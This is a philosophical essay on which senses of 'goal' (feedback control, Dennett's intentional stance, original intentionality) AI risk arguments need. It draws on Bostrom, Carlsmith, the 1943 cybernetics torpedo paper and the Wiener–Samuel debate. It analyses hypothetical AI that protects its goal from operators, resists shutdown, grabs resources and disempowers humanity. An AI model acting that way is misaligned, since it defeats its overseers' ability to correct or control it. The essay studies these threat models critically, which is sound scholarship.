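# What kind of goal AI risk arguments need: feedback control, the intentional stance and original intentionality

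## Three senses of "goal" and what the risk arguments claim

According to a leading argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, a highly capable system with the wrong goals would find power useful for achieving them, and would take that power from people. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether machines can have goals at all, and much of the disagreement is about what the word "goal" means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to the book, they write that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it wants it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied to the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, where he says that a computer has no wants or desires and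 only follows its instructions.

The dispute is more about what a system's behaviour implies than about the behaviour itself. If a system acts as though it wants something, that may or may not be a reason to expect it to resist shutdown or gather resources that nobody gave it, depending on the sense in which it has a goal. At least three senses are in use.

### The senses of the word

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because that helps it get something else. For example, hardly anyone values filing a tax return, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything they do value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses this example in *The Superintelligent Will* to warn against picturing instrumental goals as urges, since nobody has a "drive" to do their taxes.

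Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather or a desire about a meal. In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) gives "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. The term has little to do with intending in the everyday sense, since people don't intend anything by believing that it is raining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, medieval scholastics used the word, Franz Brentano revived it in the late nineteenth century, and its Latin root means being directed towards some goal or thing. If anything has intentionality, goals do, because a goal is always a goal of bringing something about, even if that thing may not exist yet.

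The first sense of "goal" comes from the study of control. A feedback goal is a state towards which a system corrects itself by measuring its distance from that state and acting to reduce that distance. The classic statement of this sense is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, counts as central to the foundation of cybernetics. A room thermostat, for example, has a feedback goal. It switches the heating on when the temperature falls below 65 degrees and off when the room is warm enough.

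The second sense comes from the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. His intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes it, we first work out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to desire, and then predict that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. A system has a stance goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour well. Someone who hears a dog scratching at the back door, and supposes that it wants to go out, can predict what it will do when the door opens without knowing anything about its brain. Whether the dog "really" has a desire is irrelevant to this sense of "goal". On Stephen Stich's reading in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), whether something counts as an intentional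 system depends on whether treating it as rational helps us predict what it does.

In the strictest sense, a machine has a goal only if the goal is about something in its own right, not because someone interprets or uses it that way. This is called original intentionality, and a shopper's desire for milk is an ordinary example. The word "milk" on a shopping list has only derived intentionality, which comes from users or designers. It is about milk only because the people who write and read the list take it that way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, which refers to John Haugeland for the distinction, gives the example of sentences in a book, which have meaning although the book has no mind. Critics such as John Searle have something like original intentionality in mind when they deny that computers have motives.

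By Dennett's standard, that the intentional stance should be the most efficient way to predict a system, a thermostat has a feedback goal and, at best, a trivial stance goal. Dennett allows that we can take the stance even towards a thermostat, and Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, shows how. He says that at noon the thermostat noticed that the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and closed the switch because it believed this would warm the room. This is a fair description, but a heating engineer would learn nothing from it that isn't in the wiring diagram. Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. He doubts that physiology would ever reveal what those behaviours have in common, whereas "it is looking for food" identifies them at once and supports predictions we could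 not otherwise make.

### Bostrom's thesis and Carlsmith's argument

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power. Bostrom's 2012 statement of it runs two claims together:

1. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final *goal*, whatever that goal is within a wide range, and in a wide range of situations.
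2. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to *pursue* those things.

One of Bostrom's examples is survival. An agent whose final goal extends into the future has a reason to keep existing, even if it places no value on its own existence, because it can then keep working toward that goal. Another example is what he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal in the future if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. Bostrom says little explicitly about power as such in the paper, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Later writers grouped the other instrumental goals under the general heading of power.

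In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

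Goal Pursuit also requires more of a system than Goal Realization does. A backup generator would help a thermostat keep the room at 65 degrees during a power cut, so Goal Realization makes sense even for a feedback goal. But a thermostat doesn't try to get a generator. Goal Pursuit needs a system that can register that a generator would help and act on that. Bostrom accordingly ties his prediction to intelligence, saying that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons.

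Joseph Carlsmith made instrumental convergence one part of a full takeover argument, which holds that misaligned AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The version in his 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it. The added italics mark where the premises rely on a goal.

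1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power (scientific research, say, or military strategy), that make and execute plans *in pursuit of objectives*, and whose models of the world represent fairly accurately what gaining power over humans would lead to.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
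3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways *because of problems with their objectives* than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, *because of problems with their objectives*, with total damage above, say, a trillion dollars.
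5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

In premise 1, the goal is part of the definition of the system. In premises 3 and 4 it is a cause, since the power-seeking is supposed to result from something wrong with the system's goals. In the shorter version that Thorstad discusses, the word "misaligned" appears in those two premises. Premises 2 and 5 rely on the goals introduced in the premises before them. Premise 6 is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be, and is the only premise that isn't about what goes on in the machine.

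As Thorstad notes, some writers treat misalignment as a property of an agent's goals and others as a property of its behaviour. Carlsmith applies the term to behaviour but defines it by reference to goals. On his definition, misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. Suppose an AI is trying to make money on the stock market, as its designer intended, and loses it through a bad forecast. The behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because the fault lies in the system's competence. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous account of how to trace unintended behaviour to objectives rather than to some other fault. This gap matters because, without some independent way to identify a system's objectives, "misaligned" could come to mean just "unwanted", and premises 3 and 4 would no longer explain why the unwanted behaviour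 should involve seeking power.

Carlsmith bases his account of having an objective on human planning, such as working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. The planner uses a model of what its actions would cause, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. A system has an objective if it does something close enough to this to justify the same predictions. It need not use any particular inner mechanism or explicitly represent the objective. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills don't qualify, but MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, does. Premise 1 therefore requires more than a feedback goal, and it includes no claim about original intentionality. It seems to require a demanding sort of stance goal, one that predicts behaviour because the system does something very like planning.

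Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "goal". Suppose that a system's behaviour promotes a certain type of outcome across many complex circumstances, that we should expect this behaviour to generalise to some new circumstance, and that seeking power there would promote the same type of outcome. Then we should expect the system to seek power there. This version depends mostly on the claim about generalisation, and Carlsmith grants that it is weaker if the system's makers selected against visible power-seeking during training. He thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on something like planning in pursuit of objectives.

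### Five questions to put to each case

The word "goal" can apply to both thermostats and would-be world rulers, so an argument can easily shift from one sense to another. The following five questions help detect such shifts. Each isolates something that the arguments above use, though none of the questions comes from the authors discussed.

1. *Does the system correct deviations?* If it does, it has a feedback goal. A ball rolling downhill ends up at the bottom without measuring how far off the bottom is.

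2. *Does it choose new means by their predicted results?* A thermostat has one response to a cold room and will repeat it with the window open. A planner would compare what its possible actions are likely to bring about, and might close the window.

3. *Does its goal reach beyond the task to its own continuation and resources?* This is a question about the scope of the goal, the part of the world whose states the goal ranks, and about whether the system's planning extends to the things that keep it running. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid which, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. That is misaligned and may do serious harm. But unless the system also hacks into extra computers, or resists its operators when they try to take the grid back, it poses no threat to humanity's future.

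4. *Does the goal persist when operators try to change it?* Anyone can give a thermostat a new goal by turning the dial. Bostrom's goal-content integrity predicts that a sufficiently intelligent agent will often have a reason to protect its goal from the dial. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

5. *Does attributing the goal predict behaviour in conditions not yet seen?* Carlsmith describes an AI that learns to reach the exit of a maze, where a green arrow marks the exit in every training example. "It is looking for the exit" and "it is looking for the green arrow" fit its record equally well, and only a maze with the arrow somewhere else can separate them. Takeover arguments depend heavily on this last question, because they concern what a system would do with a chance to seize power, and past good behaviour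 may fit several goals that diverge at exactly that point.

Answering yes to one of the five questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. A chess program, for example, might plan brilliantly but have a goal that ranks only board positions. None of the five answers settles whether a system has original intentionality, which requires a separate argument. Anyone who thinks the takeover argument needs original intentionality has to explain which prediction would fail without it.

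### Consciousness, and danger without goals

Whether machines have goals is a different question from whether they are conscious. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) stress that the case for power-seeking does not assume that AI systems will become conscious, acquire personhood or have humanlike beliefs and desires. It does assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind, and the three philosophers think this assumption may deserve further scrutiny. Consciousness could still matter to the strictest sense of "goal", which requires original intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* leaves open at the outset whether either depends on the other. Someone who holds that original intentionality requires consciousness cannot settle whether a machine has goals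 in this sense without also settling whether it is conscious. Feedback goals and stance goals do not raise this difficulty.

Not every danger from AI requires the machine to have a goal. Fortnow is sceptical about machine desires but still worries about malicious use and about people trusting these systems too much. Bales and colleagues leave human error and misuse out of their review, but add that they don't mean to imply that those risks are smaller. Self-driving cars have already killed pedestrians, and those deaths can be explained without attributing a hostile purpose to the car. Carlsmith draws a contrast with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread.

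## The target-seeking torpedo and goals as feedback control

A target-seeking torpedo steers itself towards a ship. It picks up a signal from the ship, such as propeller noise, and turns when the signal indicates that it is off course. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used this weapon in 1943 as their example of a machine with a purpose built into its working. Pickering traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback.

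### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object only through its input and output. Input is any outside event that changes the object, and output is any change that the object makes in its surroundings. They deliberately ignore what is inside. "Behaviour" then covers any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, which is too broad to be useful, so they divide it up:

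- *Active or passive.* In active behaviour the object supplies the energy for what it does. A soaring bird is passive, because the energy stays outside it.
- *Purposeful or random.* Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, this is contact with the ship.
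- *With or without feedback.* Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement once it has started, so the strike has no feedback.
- *Predictive or not.* An amoeba follows a moving source wherever it happens to be. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.
- *Orders of prediction.* The cat has to foresee one path, the mouse's, which is first-order prediction. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, the target's and the stone's. Shooting with a bow or a sling is of a higher order still.

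A clock has a purpose because somebody made it to tell the time, but it doesn't move towards a final condition, since the hands reach twelve and carry on. A gun may serve a definite purpose too, but hitting something is no part of how it works, and it works just as well if someone fires it at random. The torpedo's target does affect how the torpedo operates, so if the ship turns, the torpedo turns too. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore call the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful, even though its makers chose the goal.

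In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, von Glasersfeld (1990) adopts a helpful distinction from the cybernetician Gordon Pask. The purpose *for* a machine is what its designer or user wants from it, and the purpose *in* it is what it embodies as a result. Von Glasersfeld complains that the 1943 paper doesn't separate different kinds of purpose. The paper gives a roulette wheel as an example of a machine with no purpose, and he replies that a casino would consider the wheel a costly failure if it didn't produce random numbers.

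The words "may be interpreted" seem to imply an observer who does the interpreting. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the definition is vague and even "operationally largely meaningless", but they think the concept is too useful to give up. They defend it with an example from human action. When we lift a glass of water to drink, we select a purpose, and the muscles follow without our commanding each contraction. They conclude that our purpose is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. This may be right about people, but it doesn't show that the same is true of torpedoes. The definition of error at the end of the paper also relies on interpretation, since error is the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose". An engineer could probably identify that state from the wiring diagram, but the paper's own method rules out looking at the diagram.

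### The loop in numbers

The feedback in question is *negative* feedback, in which the error itself controls the correction. Suppose that a torpedo is heading 20 degrees to one side of a stationary ship. At regular intervals it measures its heading error, *e*, and turns back by *k* times that amount. The number *k* is the gain, or the strength of the correction. One correction takes the error from *e* to *e* − *ke*, so each error is (1 − *k*) times the last, and after *n* corrections

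*e*ₙ = (1 − *k*)ⁿ × 20.

| Gain *k* | Each error is the last one times | Errors after 20 degrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | closes in smoothly |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −10, 5, −2.5 | overshoots, but closes in |
| 2 | −1 | −20, 20, −20 | swings for ever |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | −24, 28.8, −34.56 | swings more and more widely |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 30, 45, 67.5 | turns away from the ship |

A minus sign in the third column means that the torpedo now points to the other side of the ship. The error shrinks to zero only if *k* is between 0 and 2. In the last row the correction has the wrong sign, so it adds to the error, which is positive feedback.

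In the row for 2.2, the torpedo always turns the right way but ends up further off each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe such a case without the arithmetic. A machine following a moving light overshoots so badly that it gets an even stronger stimulus to turn back, overshoots again, and misses after a series of growing swings. They attribute this to poor damping, which can turn negative feedback into positive feedback at certain frequencies. They were struck by the resemblance to patients with damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

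The patient obviously means to drink, even though he fails. By the same reasoning, the torpedo with a gain of 2.2 has the same goal as the one with a gain of 0.5 but is worse at reaching it.

The arithmetic also shows how prediction helps when the target moves. Suppose the ship's motion adds 3 degrees to the error between corrections. With a gain of 0.5, the error goes from 20 degrees to 13, 9.5 and 7.75, and settles at 6, where each correction removes 3 degrees and the ship's motion adds 3 back. The torpedo trails behind its target, like the amoeba. If it could estimate the 3 degrees in advance and add them to its turn, the error would fall towards zero as before.

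### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the paper seven years later. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* contains his comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

Some objections are about definitions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also notes that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", though its definition of a goal depends on the word. More careful definitions could deal with both points.

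Taylor's main objection is harder to answer. In von Glasersfeld's summary, Taylor thought talk of purpose was superfluous because ordinary causes explain everything these machines do. A compass needle, for example, swings back to north after any disturbance, and nobody needs a purpose to explain that. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

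Nobody disputed that ordinary causes are at work. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already said that purpose in their sense is compatible with determinism and doesn't require a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo turns because of an error that it measures now. The question is whether "purpose" marks a real difference between the torpedo and the compass. Surprisingly, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that it was desirable to call the needle's behaviour purposeful, with the resting position as the goal, even though they classed that behaviour as passive. Under the original 1943 scheme, only active behaviour could be purposeful, so the compass would not have qualified. Tugby, in *Teleology*, reports that they also counted a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

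Von Glasersfeld thinks they conceded too much. The external magnetic field wholly determines where the needle settles. A feedback mechanism responds to how a signal compares with a reference value inside it, so the same signal can produce different actions. At 65 degrees, a thermostat turns the heating on if it is set to 70 and leaves it off if it is set to 60. This looks like the better answer to Taylor, though it abandons the rule against looking inside the mechanism.

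In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener give the example of a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes the passage.

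While the chase lasts, it makes very little difference to the man whether a murderous driver or a simple guidance system is steering the car. Either way, he should expect the car to swerve after him and had better jump out of the way. But suppose he runs into a shop. A murderous driver might wait outside, go in on foot, or come back the next day. A simple guidance system has lost its signal, and what it does next depends on what its makers provided for that situation. They might have built a system that also waits, but it would need a good deal more than a loop that steers towards a man. The example shows that a machine can be dangerous in the way a pursuer is, whatever we decide about its inner life, but not that anything which pursues has the rest of a pursuer's abilities.

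In Tugby's account of the reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also held that a machine's goal can differ from what its designer intended, as when a complex weapon turns out to be disposed to hunt down targets that nobody meant it to hit. In 1960, Wiener returned to the danger of machines with the wrong purposes.

### A torpedo with no ship

In the rejoinder Taylor raised another problem, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler took up in 1959. The 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to some other object, but people often pursue things that don't exist. Tugby's example is a group of scientists searching for a nonexistent chemical element. Similarly, if someone fires a torpedo into an empty stretch of sea, there is no ship for it to reach and no signal from the goal, so the loop's heading error is undefined. Yet it seems natural to say that the torpedo is looking for a ship.

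Ordinary failure causes a similar difficulty. When behaviour never achieves anything, it is unclear what in the behaviour alone makes it directed at one goal rather than another. Tugby imagines his baby son crying at night while his parents sleep through it. The crying might have been for milk, play or a cuddle, and the observable sequence of events fits all three.

Ernest Nagel's account of goal-directed systems, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, offers one way to respond. On this account, a goal-directed system is *plastic*, meaning it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent*, meaning it makes up for disturbances along the way. More formally, suppose a system is in its goal state and a change in one of its parts would by itself take it out of that state. The system is goal-directed if its other parts would then change in ways that keep it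 there or bring it back. Plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and we can test for them by interfering with the system and watching what happens.

This definition alone is too broad. It includes a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl however we push it, and a pendulum that returns to rest. Nagel excludes them by requiring that the states of the relevant parts be independent of one another. He illustrates this with James Watt's steam engine governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the weights. Nothing in the bowl can be disconnected in this way, because the laws of motion fix the force on the ball at each position. Other writers exclude the ball and the pendulum by requiring negative feedback. Tugby wonders whether either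 requirement is necessary, since one could instead say that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree.

A torpedo in an empty sea shows no plasticity or persistence, but we can still say that it would turn towards a ship if there were one on either side. Tugby considers this reply using Scheffler's example of a dog that is trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. We might say that the dog's goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But suppose the door opens, and the dog feels freezing air on its nose and decides to stay. The dog did want to get out, yet it is false that it would leave if the door opened. We could add "provided that its goal hasn't changed", but that would make the definition of a goal circular.

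This is a serious problem for an account of dogs, which have other goals that can interfere, but it seems less serious for torpedoes. A simple torpedo has no second goal to switch to, and an engineer could work out from the circuit how it would respond to any signal without mentioning goals.

The psychologist William Powers places the goal inside the system. His *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) argues that control systems control what they sense. Such a system contains a reference signal, which specifies what its sensors should register, and it acts to make their readings match that signal. Wiener's 1948 diagram showed the reference signal as an "input" from outside, which Powers thinks misled a generation of life scientists into mistaking it for a stimulus. He says that processes inside a living thing set its reference signal, and that another name for this signal is purpose.

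On this view the torpedo's goal is something like "a loud noise dead ahead". The reference exists even when the sea is empty, so the missing ship is no longer a problem. But this changes the goal, because a floating decoy that makes the right noise satisfies it just as well as a ship does. Powers recognises the practical problem and says that designers have to make sure the input depends strictly on what the user wants controlled, and shield it from everything else. Tugby, however, finds it natural to say that a missile fooled by a decoy still had the goal of destroying its target. Perhaps both descriptions are right, one about the purpose in the machine and the other about the purpose for it.

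Some cybernetic writers would like to say that the torpedo's reference *represents* a ship. Tugby reports the obvious objection that representing something that may not exist already seems to require intentionality. If it does, a theory meant to explain goals by feedback alone is relying on a more demanding sense of "goal". Treating the reference as just a voltage avoids this problem, but then it is hard to see what makes the voltage about ships.

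### The five questions

The torpedo corrects deviations, but it doesn't choose its means by their predicted results. Its only response to an error is to turn by *k* times the error, so if there is an island between it and the ship, it will run aground.

The torpedo's goal doesn't include keeping itself going or maintaining its resources. A flat battery would stop the torpedo from reaching its target, as a wrong turn would, but a simple feedback loop doesn't measure the charge and can't increase it. The torpedo also blows itself up when it succeeds. In this it differs from organisms as Barandiaran and Rama describe them in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They define goals through means and ends that ultimately connect to the organism maintaining itself.

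The goal also doesn't persist when operators change it. A feedback loop can keep correcting for disturbances without protecting its goal. A thermostat will keep the heat on all night to offset an open window, but it switches to a new target as soon as someone turns the dial, because the error is always the distance from the current setting. Powers contrasts this with a person in a laboratory who has agreed to keep a cursor on a mark. The subject can decide to hold it a little to one side instead. The experimenter can't directly change the subject's reference, and has to stop the experiment and persuade the subject to change it.

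From the description "it is following the noise", a captain can predict a good deal about what the torpedo will do if he tries a manoeuvre that no ship has tried before. He can also infer that a noisy decoy might work, which he could not infer from "it is trying to sink a ship". Neither description gives him reason to expect the torpedo to conserve its battery or hide from the people who launched it.

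### What planning adds

To turn the torpedo into a system that seeks resources, we need to add at least a *predictive model* and a *search*. The model takes the present situation and a possible action and predicts the result. The search uses the model to predict the result of each possible action, then selects the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. If *M*(*s*, *a*) is the predicted result of action *a* in situation *s*, and *D* is the distance of a result from the goal, the system picks the *a* that makes *D*(*M*(*s*, *a*)) smallest.

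Suppose a torpedo of this kind has enough charge for 3 kilometres. Its model predicts that chasing the ship's present position will take 3.4 kilometres and that cutting across will take 2.6, so it cuts across. It saves power, although nobody gave it that goal, only because its model includes the battery. Without the battery, the model would predict that both routes end in contact, and the torpedo would have no basis for choosing between them. Even with the battery in the model, the torpedo won't recharge itself unless recharging is among the actions it searches through. A backup generator would serve the thermostat's goal too, but Thorstad's Goal Pursuit fails for the thermostat because it has no model that includes a generator and no action that gets one.

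The planning torpedo still has a feedback goal in the 1943 sense if it keeps measuring its distance from the goal and revising its plan. Rosenblueth and colleagues set no upper limit on orders of prediction. They suggest that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably can't manage the third or fourth order, and that people may be capable of much higher ones. However, an order of prediction is the number of paths a system has to foresee, not the number of its own possible actions it compares. A stone-thrower needs some idea of where the stone will go, which is a small model of the effects of acting. But he may throw by well-practised habit, without considering any other throw. An observer who sees only one throw may not be able to tell whether he did this or chose the best of a hundred possible throws.

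Some systems with feedback goals would therefore never look for a charger, while others might. A system can also plan without feedback during the action. A machine could compare a thousand possible shots, pick the best, fire, and receive no further signal from the target. It would be doing much of what Carlsmith means by planning in pursuit of an objective, but in the 1943 classification its shot would count as behavior without feedback, like a snake's strike.

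## Wiener and Samuel on game-playing machines, 1960

By 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that predicted where its possible moves would lead and chose between them, roughly as the planning torpedo would have to do. The program also learned from practice, and within about ten hours of play it could beat Samuel. In 1960, Samuel and Norbert Wiener disagreed in *Science* about whether such machines were dangerous.

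### How the checkers program learned

In the *IBM Journal* for July 1959, Samuel explains why a computer can't simply work out the perfect game of checkers. Exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. At three choices every billionth of a second, this would take 10²¹ centuries. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and further if a capture was pending. It then gave each resulting board a score:

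score = *P* + *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*t*₁₆.

Here *P* is the machine's advantage in pieces. Each *t* measures another advantage one side may have, such as more freedom to move, and each weight *w* determines how much that advantage counts.

The program couldn't just choose the move that might lead to the highest-scoring board, because the opponent would have to cooperate. Instead, it scored each move on the assumption that the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose move A leads to a board worth 6 or −2, depending on the opponent's reply, and move B leads to a board worth 3 or 1. The program would value A at −2 and B at 1, and play B.

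To find good weights, Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its own after each move. Alpha compared the score it had given the board at its previous move with the score it now got for the board by looking ahead. If the first score was 1 and the second was 4, the first was probably too low, so Alpha gave more weight to terms that had counted in its favour and less to terms that had counted against it. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three of these the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a bad formula.

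The learning procedure is a feedback loop in which the error is the difference between the two scores. In early experiments, the program compared the new score with one it had calculated before the latest change of weights, which caused a series of oscillations. Samuel likened them to the instability that long feedback delays cause in electrical circuits.

Samuel even let the program discover whether a term should count for or against a position. In a test of 28 games, at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two of them later returned to the top with the opposite sign. But he fixed *P* himself, because he regarded it as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. He noted that if he reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that.

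### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacks the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He thinks that people infer from this that they can always interfere with a machine, and so they dismiss the danger. His own thesis is that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument comes to something like this:

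1. People give a machine a purpose, such as winning a game or maximising output, and the machine selects actions that serve it.
2. If the machine learns, it may serve that purpose in ways that its designers didn't foresee and don't understand while it is running.
3. It may act too fast for people to find out what is going wrong in time to stop it.
4. The purpose they gave it may not be the one they really want.
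5. The machine may therefore do great harm, in the course of serving its purpose, before anyone intervenes.

For the second step, Wiener relies on the checkers machines. He reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play they are markedly better than the person who programmed them, and he concludes that they escape the "completely effective control" of their maker. This doesn't seem to follow. Samuel couldn't dictate each move and still have a program that beat him, but he could still control it by switching it off or changing the sign of *P*. The argument therefore depends mostly on steps 3 and 4.

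Step 3 is consistent with Wiener's view that we may sooner or later be able to understand any machine we build. But that understanding may come long after the machine has finished its work. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but lack the feedback he needs to know when to use it.

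One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is not fast by most standards, so step 3 depends on how quickly the machine acts compared with how quickly its owner finds things out.

Another example is a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a "push-button war". It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory don't match what we want for our country, Wiener says, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

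Wiener concludes that if we use a machine that we can't interfere with once we have started it, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes this sentence as an early version of the problem of aligning AI with human values, but leaves out the clause that explains why we can't interfere, which is that the action is so fast and irrevocable that we don't have the data to intervene in time. A reader of the shortened version might suppose that the machine prevents us from interfering.

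None of the five steps mentions a mind. Wiener had helped to define "purpose" in 1943 as direction towards a final condition, so the word need not imply a mind, and a scoring formula is enough of a purpose for this argument. He also credits learning machines with "originality" and writes of their "tactical intentions", but the argument works just as well if we replace these phrases with "unforeseen moves" and "what the moves are leading up to".

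Wiener's analogy between machines and slaves is harder to translate. He says that slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. He imagines a clever Greek slave dominating a less intelligent Roman master, and says that as machines improve, we come nearer to the catastrophe that the writer Samuel Butler foresaw, in which machines dominate people. But the Greek slave had wishes of his own, which is presumably why his intelligence threatened his master. If Wiener meant that machines will dominate us for the same reason, he needed a reason to think they will have something like those wishes, and he gives none. Perhaps he meant only that people come to depend on the judgement of whoever is cleverer. Either way, the argument about purpose and speed doesn't need the analogy.

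### Samuel's reply

Samuel published his refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960, under the same title. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that hasn't been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel says that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

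Wiener had brought up a genie himself, in a list of tales about magic that works too literally. It was a poor choice, because that genie has vowed to kill the fisherman who releases him, and so seems to have a will. Another tale on the list, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", fits better. A man uses the paw to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, his son is killed by factory machinery, and the company sends the father £200 as consolation. He gets exactly what he asked for, and it is a disaster even if nothing wished him harm. Samuel's remark about the genie does not rebut this kind of case, and the bottle factory is another example of it, without the magic.

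The claim that nothing comes out except what people put in has two readings. It may mean that the program and its inputs determine everything the machine does, which is true of the checkers program and which Wiener doesn't need to deny. Or it may mean that people foresaw or intended everything the machine does. This would contradict Wiener, but Samuel's own program is a counterexample. Samuel didn't choose the weights it ended up with, and if he could have foreseen all its good moves, he could have played them himself.

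Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" also obscures the difference between what people specify and what they want, which is what worries Wiener. Suppose Samuel had reversed the sign of *P* by mistake. The program would have practised for hours and become excellent at a game he didn't want it to play. It would have had no will, and it would have followed his instructions exactly. Practice wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because the learning procedure didn't change *P*.

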